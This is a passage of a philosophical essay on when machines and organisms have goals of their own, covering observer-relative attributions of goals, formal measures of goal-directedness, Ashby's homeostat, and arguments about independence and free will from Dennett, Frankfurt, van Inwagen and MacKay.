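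### Missile, pacemaker, robot and bacterium

A heat-seeking missile has a goal in it, because it turns to keep the heat of an aircraft's engine in the centre of its sensor's view. Neither Jonas nor the biological theorists would call that goal the missile's own, because nothing the missile does keeps it in existence, and it blows itself up if it succeeds. Self-destruction alone does not settle whether a goal is something's own, since a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. But the bee has needed food all its life, whereas the missile may have been stored for ten years without needing to do anything.

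A common type of artificial pacemaker monitors the heart and sends an electrical pulse only if no natural beat has come within a set time, such as one second. The purpose in it is to prevent long gaps between beats, and the purpose for it is to keep the patient well. It helps to maintain a living system but doesn't seem to share in the patient's goals. The body doesn't make or repair it, it can go on sending pulses after the patient has died, and if it fails, the patient suffers rather than the device.

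The heart's natural pacemaker is a small patch of cells that does much the same job as an electronic pacemaker. It helps to keep alive the body that maintains it, so the organisational account gives it an internal function. Maturana and Varela allow an investigator to treat such a regulatory part as an allopoietic machine by specifying its inputs and outputs. Described this way, it could look very like the electronic device. Its cells also maintain themselves, but it doesn't follow that they have the goal of keeping the person alive.

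A robot that must recharge itself comes closer to having needs. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. A tortoise with a full battery turned away from very bright light, but when its battery ran low it approached a bright lamp in its hutch, where it could recharge. Its behaviour therefore helped keep it running, which neither the missile nor the pacemaker does for itself.

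Jonas's contrast between running and existing still counts against the tortoise. A tortoise with a flat battery is an intact machine that somebody can recharge next year, whereas a starved animal is dead. The contrast is less sharp than he supposed, because some animals can also stop and start again. Tardigrades can dry out, almost stop metabolising and revive years later in water. But a tardigrade, unlike Walter's tortoise, made its own body. If a robot used materials it had gathered to make and replace its own battery, circuits and casing, Maturana and Varela would have to call it alive. Theories that ground goals in self-maintenance would then give little reason to deny it goals of its own.

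A bacterium already does all this. It maintains the structures that let it swim, and it swims towards the sugar that it uses to maintain them. On Di Paolo's view, running out of sugar is bad for the bacterium itself, and no designer or user is involved. This is the strongest case that something can have a goal of its own without intending anything. In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) discuss agency in terms of autonomy theory and count the transition from agency to cognition among the challenges the theory faces. The bacterium has a goal if that requires only that its survival depends on reaching it, but if reaching it must also matter to the bacterium as drinking matters to the patient, nobody knows whether it does.

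## The observer's part in attributing a goal

Two biologists can agree about every turn a bacterium makes and still disagree about whether it has a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow allowed for such disagreement when they called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The goal might be something biologists discover in the bacterium, or only a convenient way of describing it. It might also depend on both the bacterium and the biologists, which raises the question of what each contributes.

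### Predicting with beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as its makers intended, as most people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace the program's millions of steps, but can assume the computer wants to win and will notice a threat to its queen.

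Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts what a system does, the system really has beliefs and desires, because having them involves nothing more. But the strategy has to predict more than we could without it. If we credit a lectern with a desire to stay where it is, we correctly predict that it will stay, but anyone who knows what a lectern is could predict that anyway.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a similar view. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. He wrote that machines "as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs".

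Beliefs are easy to ascribe to a thermostat, but doing so usually adds little because its structure is well known. McCarthy thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for things whose structure people hardly know. Even an engineer with a complete listing of a program may need to ascribe beliefs to it, however, because its present state is usually hidden and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing a false belief can also help people locate a fault. If a lamp is warming a thermostat's sensor, a repairer who is told that the thermostat "thinks the room is warmer than it is" can look for the problem at the sensor rather than the furnace.

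### Searle and the thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy had taken a figure of speech literally. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold, and just right. Searle admired McCarthy's courage but called this his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers.

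Searle gave his reasons more fully in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he distinguished intrinsic from "as-if" intentionality. A thirsty man really wants water, whereas a gardener who calls a lawn thirsty means only that it looks as if it wanted water. For Searle, the thermostat's beliefs are like the lawn's thirst. He added that if as-if intentionality were enough for a mind, everything would have one, since even a stream behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom of the hill.

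Dennett and McCarthy both asked what an ascription is useful for, so the stream is not a good objection to either of them. Anyone who knows that water runs downhill learns nothing more from hearing that the stream wants to. The thirsty man is a better objection, because he would still be thirsty even if a physiologist could predict all his movements without mentioning thirst and so had no more use for the ascription.

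### What a perfect physicist would miss

Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A Martian and a human hear a woman on the telephone ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and tell him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that two people will soon arrive by car, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

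The Martian has also missed what the husband's possible trips have in common. The husband would still have arrived with the wine if he had taken another road or bought it at a different shop. These trips are physically quite different, but in each one he has agreed to bring the wine and intends to do so.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained when a pattern in behaviour is more than a fiction. Data contain a pattern if someone could describe them more briefly than by listing every item. For example, "01 five hundred times" replaces a list of a thousand digits, whereas the results of a thousand coin tosses will almost certainly have no shorter description. Whether a shorter description exists depends on the data, not on whether anyone has looked for it. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might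 be no further fact about which observer was right.

Dennett's argument is a good answer to the charge that attributed goals are merely fictional, but not to the example of the thirsty man. A thermostat's behaviour can contain a real pattern without the thermostat feeling anything. The argument therefore supports attributing a goal only in the thinner sense that applies to a torpedo.

### Changing what an action does

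*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned Dennett's idea that reasons move agents into an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule connecting what it senses with what it does, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug, but it is not an agent, because it would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider.

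In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. The two figures then change places, and a mouse that has learned about the ice from earlier trials will choose left.

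The same method can distinguish a goal from a means to it. The mouse might want the cheese, or it might want to be on the right-hand square for its own sake. If the experimenters change the setup so that whether the mouse gets the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice.

A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch on the cooler when the room is cold and make the room colder. Opening a window would not have revealed this failure, because the thermostat responds by running the heater longer under the same rule. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness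 from the process that created them. This resembles the historical reading of Wright's definition, but it counts the designers' responsiveness as part of the system being tested.

The proof that the procedure correctly identifies agents relies on strong assumptions, including that agents choose the best available policy after every change, which real mice do not do. The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model leaves out the cheese but includes the mouse's position, the procedure will identify the position as the goal.

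### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They also started from Dennett, and asked how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. An investigator calculates the score as follows:

1. Express the goal as a utility function, for example +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
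2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random pattern of choices that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Find which of these patterns best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare it with a random guess.

For one choice among n options, the formula is

score = maximum over m of the average of [ln m(choice | situation) − ln(1/n)].

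Here m is any of the patterns from step 2, m(choice | situation) is the probability m gives to the system's choice, and ln is the natural logarithm. The average is over the system's own behaviour. If there are several choices, the investigator sums the bracketed terms for all of them before averaging.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, with equal chances, and goes towards it with probability a. A pattern that gives this choice probability q has an average of a ln q + (1 − a) ln(1 − q) + ln 2. That is highest when q equals a, so

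score = ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a),

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | about 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | about 0.19 |
| Never | about 0.69 |

One can read the score as a measure of evidence. If a mouse goes to the cheese ten times in a row, the hypothesis that it always seeks cheese makes its behaviour 1,024 times more probable than the hypothesis that it moves at random. The natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 6.9, or 0.69 for each choice. If the mouse goes to the cheese eight times out of ten, the best goal hypothesis makes its choices only about seven times more probable than chance does.

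A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 for seeking cheese because the cheese is on the left half the time. More oddly, in the last row of the table, a mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as high as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

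They also tried the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a grid of 40 squares without falling off a cliff. The score for reaching the target was 2.4 when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, and 0.20 when it did so half the time. For agents that moved as well as possible, enlarging the target from one square to four halved the score, from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of moving succeeded. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best explained the movements, the score stayed above 30. These agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so their movements were strong evidence for a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

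The measure works less well for the rock in the pipe. If an investigator treats "fits" and "does not fit" as the rock's two options, and the rock fits every time, the rock scores ln 2 for blocking the pipe. Changing the pipe, as Kenton and colleagues would, reveals the mistake. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the conditions in which the system is acting, and suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

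### Cheese that is not there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse moves around a grid after the cheese has been removed. All its movements are then equally useless for getting cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. Scheffler's example of a cat waiting at an empty mousehole raised the same difficulty for feedback accounts of purpose.

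In this example, a score of 0 doesn't mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already warned that a system may be goal-directed even when evidence for a goal is lacking. An investigator would learn more by putting the cheese back and observing the mouse again.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a more general argument about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. Experiments can distinguish between some of these candidates, for example by offering the mouse other food, but adding another detail always creates a new one.

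This rules out a complete and final description of the mouse's goal. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the mouse has a goal, because human goals are also incomplete. A man who goes out to buy bread may not have considered whether he wants it sliced. If he hasn't, an investigator who can't find out which kind he wants has not overlooked anything.

They also doubt that looking inside a system will show what its goal is. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a fair test, the program did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can have so many physical forms that it leaves no distinctive internal trace. Two artificial tasks are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and they concede that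 the program may have been unsuitable. In a thermostat, at least, an engineer who knows the wiring can find the reference value and change it.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not want researchers to give up such measures. They say that a score describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to observe it, and that researchers should state the model's assumptions.

### Where the system ends

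Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. In their view, one can call something an agent only relative to a frame made up of four decisions:

- where the boundary between the system and its surroundings lies;
- which variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its actions;
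- what counts as pursuing a goal in a meaningful way;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. An observer could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone cannot rule out every such hypothesis, because a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. The observer therefore needs a further principle, such as Dennett's criterion of usefulness, to exclude goals like the rock's.

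In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) shows that attributing a goal can depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. She uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a tiny door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left, whatever its initial state. An observer who considers only the gas sees many initial states leading to one result, and could say that the gas wants to shrink. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, different initial states lead to different results, because the memory records where the molecules began.

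Samengo concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers and do not exist in themselves. Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, although they describe their argument as philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame.

### Relative but not arbitrary

A claim can depend on the observer's frame of reference without being arbitrary. A woman asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true. An observer can choose either frame, but is not free to choose her speed within it, and the choice does not affect when she arrives. The comparison with goals is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for goals.

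McCarthy gave a more everyday example. One ski instructor says a pupil fell because he did not bend his knees, and another says he fell because he did not put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and McCarthy thought that within such a theory the judgment could be quite rigorous. Similarly, two observers who disagree about whether a torpedo is heading for a ship or a lighthouse can find out by moving the ship.

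Some frames are better than others for a given purpose. Samengo supposes that the demon takes weekends off. An observer who thinks that the gas wants to shrink will predict badly every weekend and would do better to include the demon. She adds that people who see intentions behind everything predict poorly. In other cases, two frames are equally good because observers use them to answer different questions. An engineer who draws the boundary around a thermostat and its furnace will find that they keep the hall at 20 degrees. A visitor who includes the householder may find that the whole arrangement keeps her comfortable, since she turns the dial down when she is too warm.

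A goal therefore depends on both the system and the observer's description of it. The observer chooses the boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, and the system's behaviour determines which candidates survive the tests. This supplies much of the limit on interpretation that was missing from the phrase "may be interpreted". Observers who disagree about what a goal requires, as they do over the compass needle, still have to choose which requirements to adopt.

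The stronger view, that a goal exists only because an observer attributes it, leads to a regress. Samengo holds that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed, because brains do it in order to predict. If every goal needed an observer, the observer's goal of predicting would need another observer, and so on. Samengo suggests that the self is observed from within the same brain, but admits that her account of this is unfinished. An observer inside the brain would still have the goal of predicting, and so would need an observer too. The weaker view avoids this regress. People choose the terms in which they describe a thermostat, but it will still start the furnace in an empty house when the hall gets too cold.

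## Independent action and free will

A thermostat starts the furnace in an empty house without anyone telling it to, so it is tempting to say that it acts on its own. One could extend that thought into an argument:

1. A thermostat corrects its errors by negative feedback.
2. Anything that does this is directed to a goal.
3. Anything directed to a goal acts independently.
4. Anything that acts independently has free will.

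If feedback gives a system a goal, a goal makes it independent, and independence gives it free will, then thermostats have free will, which hardly anyone believes. The step from feedback to a goal is fairly safe, because most accounts of goal-directedness include the thermostat. The step from a goal to independence works only if a system can act independently when someone else sets its goal. The step from independence to free will is doubtful even for animals. A cat hunts without instructions, but many people who would call its hunting independent would hesitate to say that it has free will.

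### Who sets the reference value

A launched torpedo is independent of its crew in that it makes all its own course corrections and they can't steer it or call it back. But it follows ships because engineers built it to, and it can't adopt a different goal.

In Powers's theory, an organism's reference values lie inside it, where other people cannot adjust them directly. A landlady can turn down a thermostat, but she can only persuade or bribe a lodger who likes his room hot. Still, the lodger may not have chosen his preference, and a patient with a fever does not choose the temperature his body maintains, just as a thermostat does not set its own dial.

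Suppose an engineer builds a thermostat that adjusts its own setting to keep the gas bill under £100 a month. In a sense the thermostat now selects the temperature, but a person set the £100 limit. A second device could adjust that limit, but it would need a standard of its own, and so on. People face the same regress. A woman who gives up smoking for her health may never have chosen to value health. The philosopher Galen Strawson has used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. If independence required choosing every standard one uses, no person would have it, so it is more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree. A system is more independent if it can revise more of its own means and ends.

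### A machine that changes its own connections

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could change how it pursued a goal. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four units, each with a magnet that swings from side to side. The position of each magnet controls a current that flows to the other units and moves their magnets. A stepping switch in each unit determines how strongly an incoming current acts on the magnet, and in which direction. If a magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moves to the next position and keeps stepping until the magnet stays within the limit. Ashby took the switch settings from a table of random numbers.

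In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed a connection, so that each correction pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable. The switches moved until they reached settings that restored stability. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

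Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase every roll until the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but then its switches would move until they reached a setting that levelled the aeroplane. Ashby called such systems ultrastable. He estimated that an engineer has to adjust at least a thousand quantities to stabilise an ordinary system with a thousand variables, but has to specify only about six things if the system is ultrastable.

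One of the things the engineer still specifies is the limit at which the switches move, and this sets the machine's goal. Ashby shows how easily an outsider can change it. Suppose an ultrastable machine keeps its input between 0 and 10, and the input depends on some outside quantity *a* according to

input = 5*a* + *b*.

If *b* is −20, the machine will hold *a* between 4 and 6. If someone changes *b* to 5, it will hold *a* between −1 and 1. In general it keeps *a* within one unit of 1 − *b*/5, so whoever controls *b* controls the goal. Similarly, a machine that moves towards bright light will seek red places if someone puts a red filter over its sensor, and green places if the filter is green.

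Ashby could also train the homeostat without changing its limits. Whenever he pushed one magnet and another moved the same way, he forced a third past its limit. After he had done this twice, the second magnet moved the opposite way.

The homeostat is more independent than a thermostat in how it reaches its goal, but not in what that goal is. Its designer doesn't know which connections it will settle on, but has determined what they must achieve. Ashby thought that something similar could be true of animals. A change in the level of a sex hormone can switch a mammal from one goal to another, and the switch itself may be simple even if the behaviour that follows is complex.

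### Choosing means and choosing ends

In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), the management scientist Russell Ackoff classified systems by whether they choose their means, their ends or both. He and the psychologist Fred Emery developed the distinction in their book *On Purposeful Systems* (1972).

| Type of system | Means | Ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Vary, but each event determines the reaction | Fixed | A heating system |
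| Goal-seeking | Chosen | Fixed | An electronic rat that solves mazes |
| Purposive | Chosen | Vary, but the situation determines them | A computer that plays several games |
| Purposeful | Chosen | Chosen | A human being |

Ackoff used "purposeful" much more narrowly than Rosenblueth and colleagues did. He put the thermostat, which they would have called purposeful, in his lowest class, state-maintaining systems, along with the compass. The homeostat is goal-seeking, because it can respond to the same deviation in different ways until one of them works. Ackoff also classed automatic pilots as goal-seeking, but the one Ashby describes fits better among the state-maintaining systems, since it keeps making the same correction however bad the result.

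For Ackoff, a purposeful system "displays will" because it can change its goals "under constant conditions". But a thermostat that selected its setting every hour by throwing electronic dice would also do this, and nobody would say that it has a will. Ackoff can't exclude it by requiring that the system prefer some goals to others, because he measures the value of an outcome to a system by the probability that the system will produce it when every outcome is available. By that measure, a thermostat with dice loaded towards 20 degrees would prefer 20 degrees.

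Whether a deterministic system can be purposeful also depends on which conditions must stay constant. If these include everything inside the system, it cannot be purposeful, because the same complete state would always lead to the same goal. But Ackoff counted only the properties relevant to the research as part of a system's state. By that standard, a man who orders fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday may be in the same state on both days, although his brain has changed in ways no researcher recorded.

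Systems engineers have since widened the class of purposeful systems. SEBoK's *Purposeful (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for the profession, includes "sufficiently complex machines". *Purposive (glossary)* (2025), from the same work, puts people who perform set tasks on demand in the lower, purposive class with most machines. The second entry is more faithful to Ackoff because its classification depends on who chose the task. Complexity is a poor test, since a complex program may have a single goal that its programmer fixed.

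*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) argues that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour in relation to an active target, but not why that target became active and others did not. Suppose a personal AI assistant simultaneously receives an urgent warning from its user's workplace, some family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours. The warning should probably come first, but if the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first. A separate feedback loop could handle each matter, but none of these loops would determine the order.

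Ferreira presents a theory without experiments, but the equation for the proportional heater supports him on this point because nothing in it determines the reference value. An engineer could add a higher loop to rank the alerts, but that loop would need standards for ranking them.

Ferreira counts an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a revocable authorisation for it to act on their behalf, wherever its goals came from. By this definition, a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, but one that writes code for a developer is not. This is a sensible way to decide who is answerable for what an agent does, but it is less informative about the agent itself, because a program working for a company could become autonomous when the company dissolved, without any change in how the program worked.

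### Frankfurt's spider

An agent may not need to choose its own ends to act independently. Harry Frankfurt's 1978 philosophy essay *The Problem of Action* compares a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is acting. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* quotes Frankfurt's description of the general problem, which is to explain the contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him".

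Frankfurt thought the contrast is the same for spiders as for people, so it can't depend on abilities that only people have, such as reflecting on reasons. His own explanation is close to cybernetics. He thought behaviour is purposive if some mechanism is ready to adjust it when outside forces would interfere with its course. The mechanism need not intervene. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but he is still guiding the car because he would brake or steer if necessary.

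Frankfurt distinguished guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this movement is purposive, but the person doesn't guide it. A thermostat starting a furnace differs from a child starting it by pressing the switch, much as a spider walking by itself differs from one moved by strings. But the thermostat is more like the pupil than the walking spider. It consists of little more than its regulating mechanism, so there is no larger agent to which its adjustments could belong. The homeostat adds a second mechanism that changes the first, but this too is only a regulating mechanism.

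Frankfurt's argument depends on a spider that acts without intentions, and the lecture questions whether anyone can be sure that spiders have none. This doubt is reasonable because some jumping spiders take long detours towards their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, but a simpler animal could replace the spider in the argument. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises the existing versions of the guidance approach and prefers Anscombe's. It keeps Frankfurt's idea that actions and mere movements are different from the start, so adding guidance to a movement cannot make it an action.

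If Frankfurt is right, an animal can act independently without reflecting on its goals, but this falls far short of free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the spider's activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action, and Frankfurt held that free will requires more than intentional action.

### Chance and necessity

In the first chapter of *Cybernetics*, Wiener argued that quantum mechanics does not provide the human freedom that some people hoped to find in it. Newton's laws seemed to fix the future completely, while in quantum mechanics even complete knowledge of the past and present allows only statistical predictions. But Wiener wrote that "the chance of the quantum theoretician is not the ethical freedom of the Augustinian", and that Tyche, the Greek goddess of chance, was as relentless as Ananke, the goddess of necessity.

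If a thermostat were connected to a lump of radioactive material, so that the furnace sometimes started when an atom decayed, the thermostat would be less reliable but no freer. If the homeostat's switch settings depended on radioactive decay instead of being fixed, nobody could predict its next connections, but the machine would have no more control over them than before. If a random event in a man's brain made him hit his neighbour, he might reasonably plead that he had not done it freely.

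Wiener was also answering the vitalists, who held that physics could not account for life. The philosopher Henri Bergson had contrasted the reversible time of Newton's physics, in which nothing new happens, with the irreversible time of living things. Wiener argued that thermostats, target-seeking missiles and other modern automata exist in irreversible time too. They receive messages, store them and respond later, and engineers design them to work well across a range of inputs that can be described only statistically. He concluded that the vitalists were right about time, but that this gave no support to morality or religion, because the new mechanics was "fully as mechanistic as the old".

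Wiener's remark counts against the view that chance is enough for freedom, but it does not show that freedom is compatible with determinism. Some philosophers still think freedom requires chance, though not chance alone. Robert Kane considers a person who has good reasons for each of two options and is trying to choose both at once. Even if chance affects which effort succeeds, she will have acted for reasons of her own. The thermostat and the homeostat have no reasons for what they do, so adding chance could not make them act for reasons of their own. Kane still has to explain why the person is responsible for succeeding in one effort and not the other.

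### Freedom as control

Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Daniel Dennett, who devised the intentional stance, based his compatibilism on control. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The past does not control anyone in this sense, because it has no wants and gets no feedback about what people do. One of his examples is the Viking spacecraft, which was as deterministic as a clock but controlled its own descent to Mars because radio signals took too long for engineers on Earth to steer it.

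Dennett thought that an agent whose actions are determined could still have done otherwise, because claims about what someone could have done concern what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Suppose a golfer misses a short putt and says that he could have holed it. If he nearly always succeeds from that distance, he is right, whereas a beginner who holes one putt in fifty would probably be wrong to say so.

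If "could have done otherwise" means that a system would have acted differently in different circumstances, even a thermostat could have done otherwise. It left the furnace off at 21 degrees but would have started it at 19. The homeostat would also have coped with a reversed connection. A person can respond to a much wider range of differences, including arguments, warnings and other people's attempts to control her. She can also ask whether what she wants is worth having. Dennett thought that free will developed by degrees, so he could place all three on one scale and still say that only the person has enough control to be held responsible. The drawback is that the scale has no sharp point at which free will begins.

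Incompatibilists reply that the golfer did not face slightly different circumstances. Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of their argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983):

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before anyone was born, together with the laws of nature, implies everything that people do now.
2. Nobody has any choice about what the world was like then.
3. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
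4. If people have no choice about certain facts, they have no choice about what those facts imply.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about what they do.

Feedback makes no difference to this argument. The heater's output responds to the weather and the dial, but the distant past had already fixed the weather, the dial setting and the response. The same is true of the homeostat's changes to its connections and of a person's deliberation. Van Inwagen could accept the 1943 view that purpose is compatible with determinism and still deny that a deterministic controller is free.

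Compatibilists usually answer van Inwagen by questioning what it means to have a choice. David Lewis thought that a person whose actions are determined may still have been able to raise her hand when she did not. If she had raised it, the past or the laws would have been slightly different, but it does not follow that she has the power to break a law. This reply works only if "able" can mean what Lewis needs it to mean, and philosophers still disagree about that.

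Frankfurt instead attacked the argument's importance. Many people had assumed that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's counterexamples, as Greenspan explains, someone acts for his own reasons, unaware that other causes would have produced the same result. Suppose Jones decides to steal a car. Unknown to him, a neurosurgeon has put a device in his head that would have made him steal it if he had shown any sign of hesitating. He does not hesitate, so the device stays idle. Jones could not have avoided stealing the car, but he seems just as responsible as any other thief.

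Frankfurt's account of the spider creates a difficulty for this example. If the device had taken over, it would have guided Jones's movements as the boy guided the spider's legs, and the theft would not have been Jones's action. So Jones could after all have avoided stealing the car himself. Frankfurt can reply that this alternative is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible.

### Wanting one's own desires

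In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt proposed that a free will requires more than being able to do what one wants. Sider explains Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain desire to be one's will. A smoker might want a cigarette but also want their desire to stop smoking to be the one they act on.

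If someone wants not to be moved by her desire to smoke but smokes anyway, she has done what she wanted, but her will isn't the one she wanted to have. *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* quotes Frankfurt's condition that a person with free will "is free to want what he wants to want". Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it.

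The spider is presumably a wanton, Harry Frankfurt's term for a creature that has desires but no preferences about which of them it acts on. A thermostat has at most one state resembling a desire, and nothing like an attitude towards it. The homeostat is more interesting because it has two levels, and the higher level changes the lower one when the lower one fails. But the higher level changes only how the magnets return to the centre, and nothing in the machine assesses whether they should return there.

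One could build a machine closer to Frankfurt's description, such as a thermostat with a second controller that detects when the comfort setting is overriding the economy setting and reverses their order. If a second-order volition were only a control on which goal prevails, this machine would have one. Most people would say that the machine, unlike the smoker, doesn't care which one prevails. That may be right, but if so, the smoker differs from the machine in something other than levels of control.

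Frankfurt's theory also faces a problem when applied to people. A hypnotist could give someone both a desire to collect stamps and a wish for that desire to govern his life. The two would agree, but the hypnotist would have set them both. Frankfurt was willing to accept that such a person could be free, because he thought freedom depends on whether a person identifies with his desires, not on how he came to have them. Anyone who thinks that freedom depends on who sets the reference value will find this hard to accept.

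### Predictions and questions without answers

*On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), by Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argues that people could be free in an important sense even if their brains worked like clocks. Suppose a neuroscientist knows everything about a woman's brain and calculates that she will order tea. If he tells her this and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state on which he based the calculation. He may be able to allow for that and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But if she did not believe it, her brain would be in yet another state, and she might order coffee, in which case she would have been right to reject the prediction. So until she makes up her mind, there is no prediction that she would be mistaken to disbelieve.

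MacKay accepted that the scientist could write "tea" on a piece of paper, keep it hidden and turn out to be right. An incompatibilist will say this is enough to show that her choice was never open. MacKay replied that the scientist's belief, though correct for him, was not one she would have been bound to accept. This explains why it makes sense for her to deliberate, but it doesn't show that she could have ordered coffee instead in exactly the same circumstances.

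MacKay's argument does not apply to a thermostat or a homeostat, because a forecast attached to either machine does not affect what it does. But it is easy to build a box that lights a lamp if someone types "off" and leaves it dark if someone types "on". Nobody can type a true prediction of the lamp's state into this box, yet the box obviously isn't free. MacKay could reply that the box does not believe anything, but then his account depends on the capacity for belief and not just on the failure of predictions.

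Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist and a leading figure in later cybernetics, argued in a 1990 lecture that people can decide only those questions that are in principle undecidable. The rules of arithmetic already settle whether 7,918 is divisible by two, so there is nothing to choose. In his view, no rules settle questions such as how the universe began, and people are therefore free to choose an answer and responsible for their choice.

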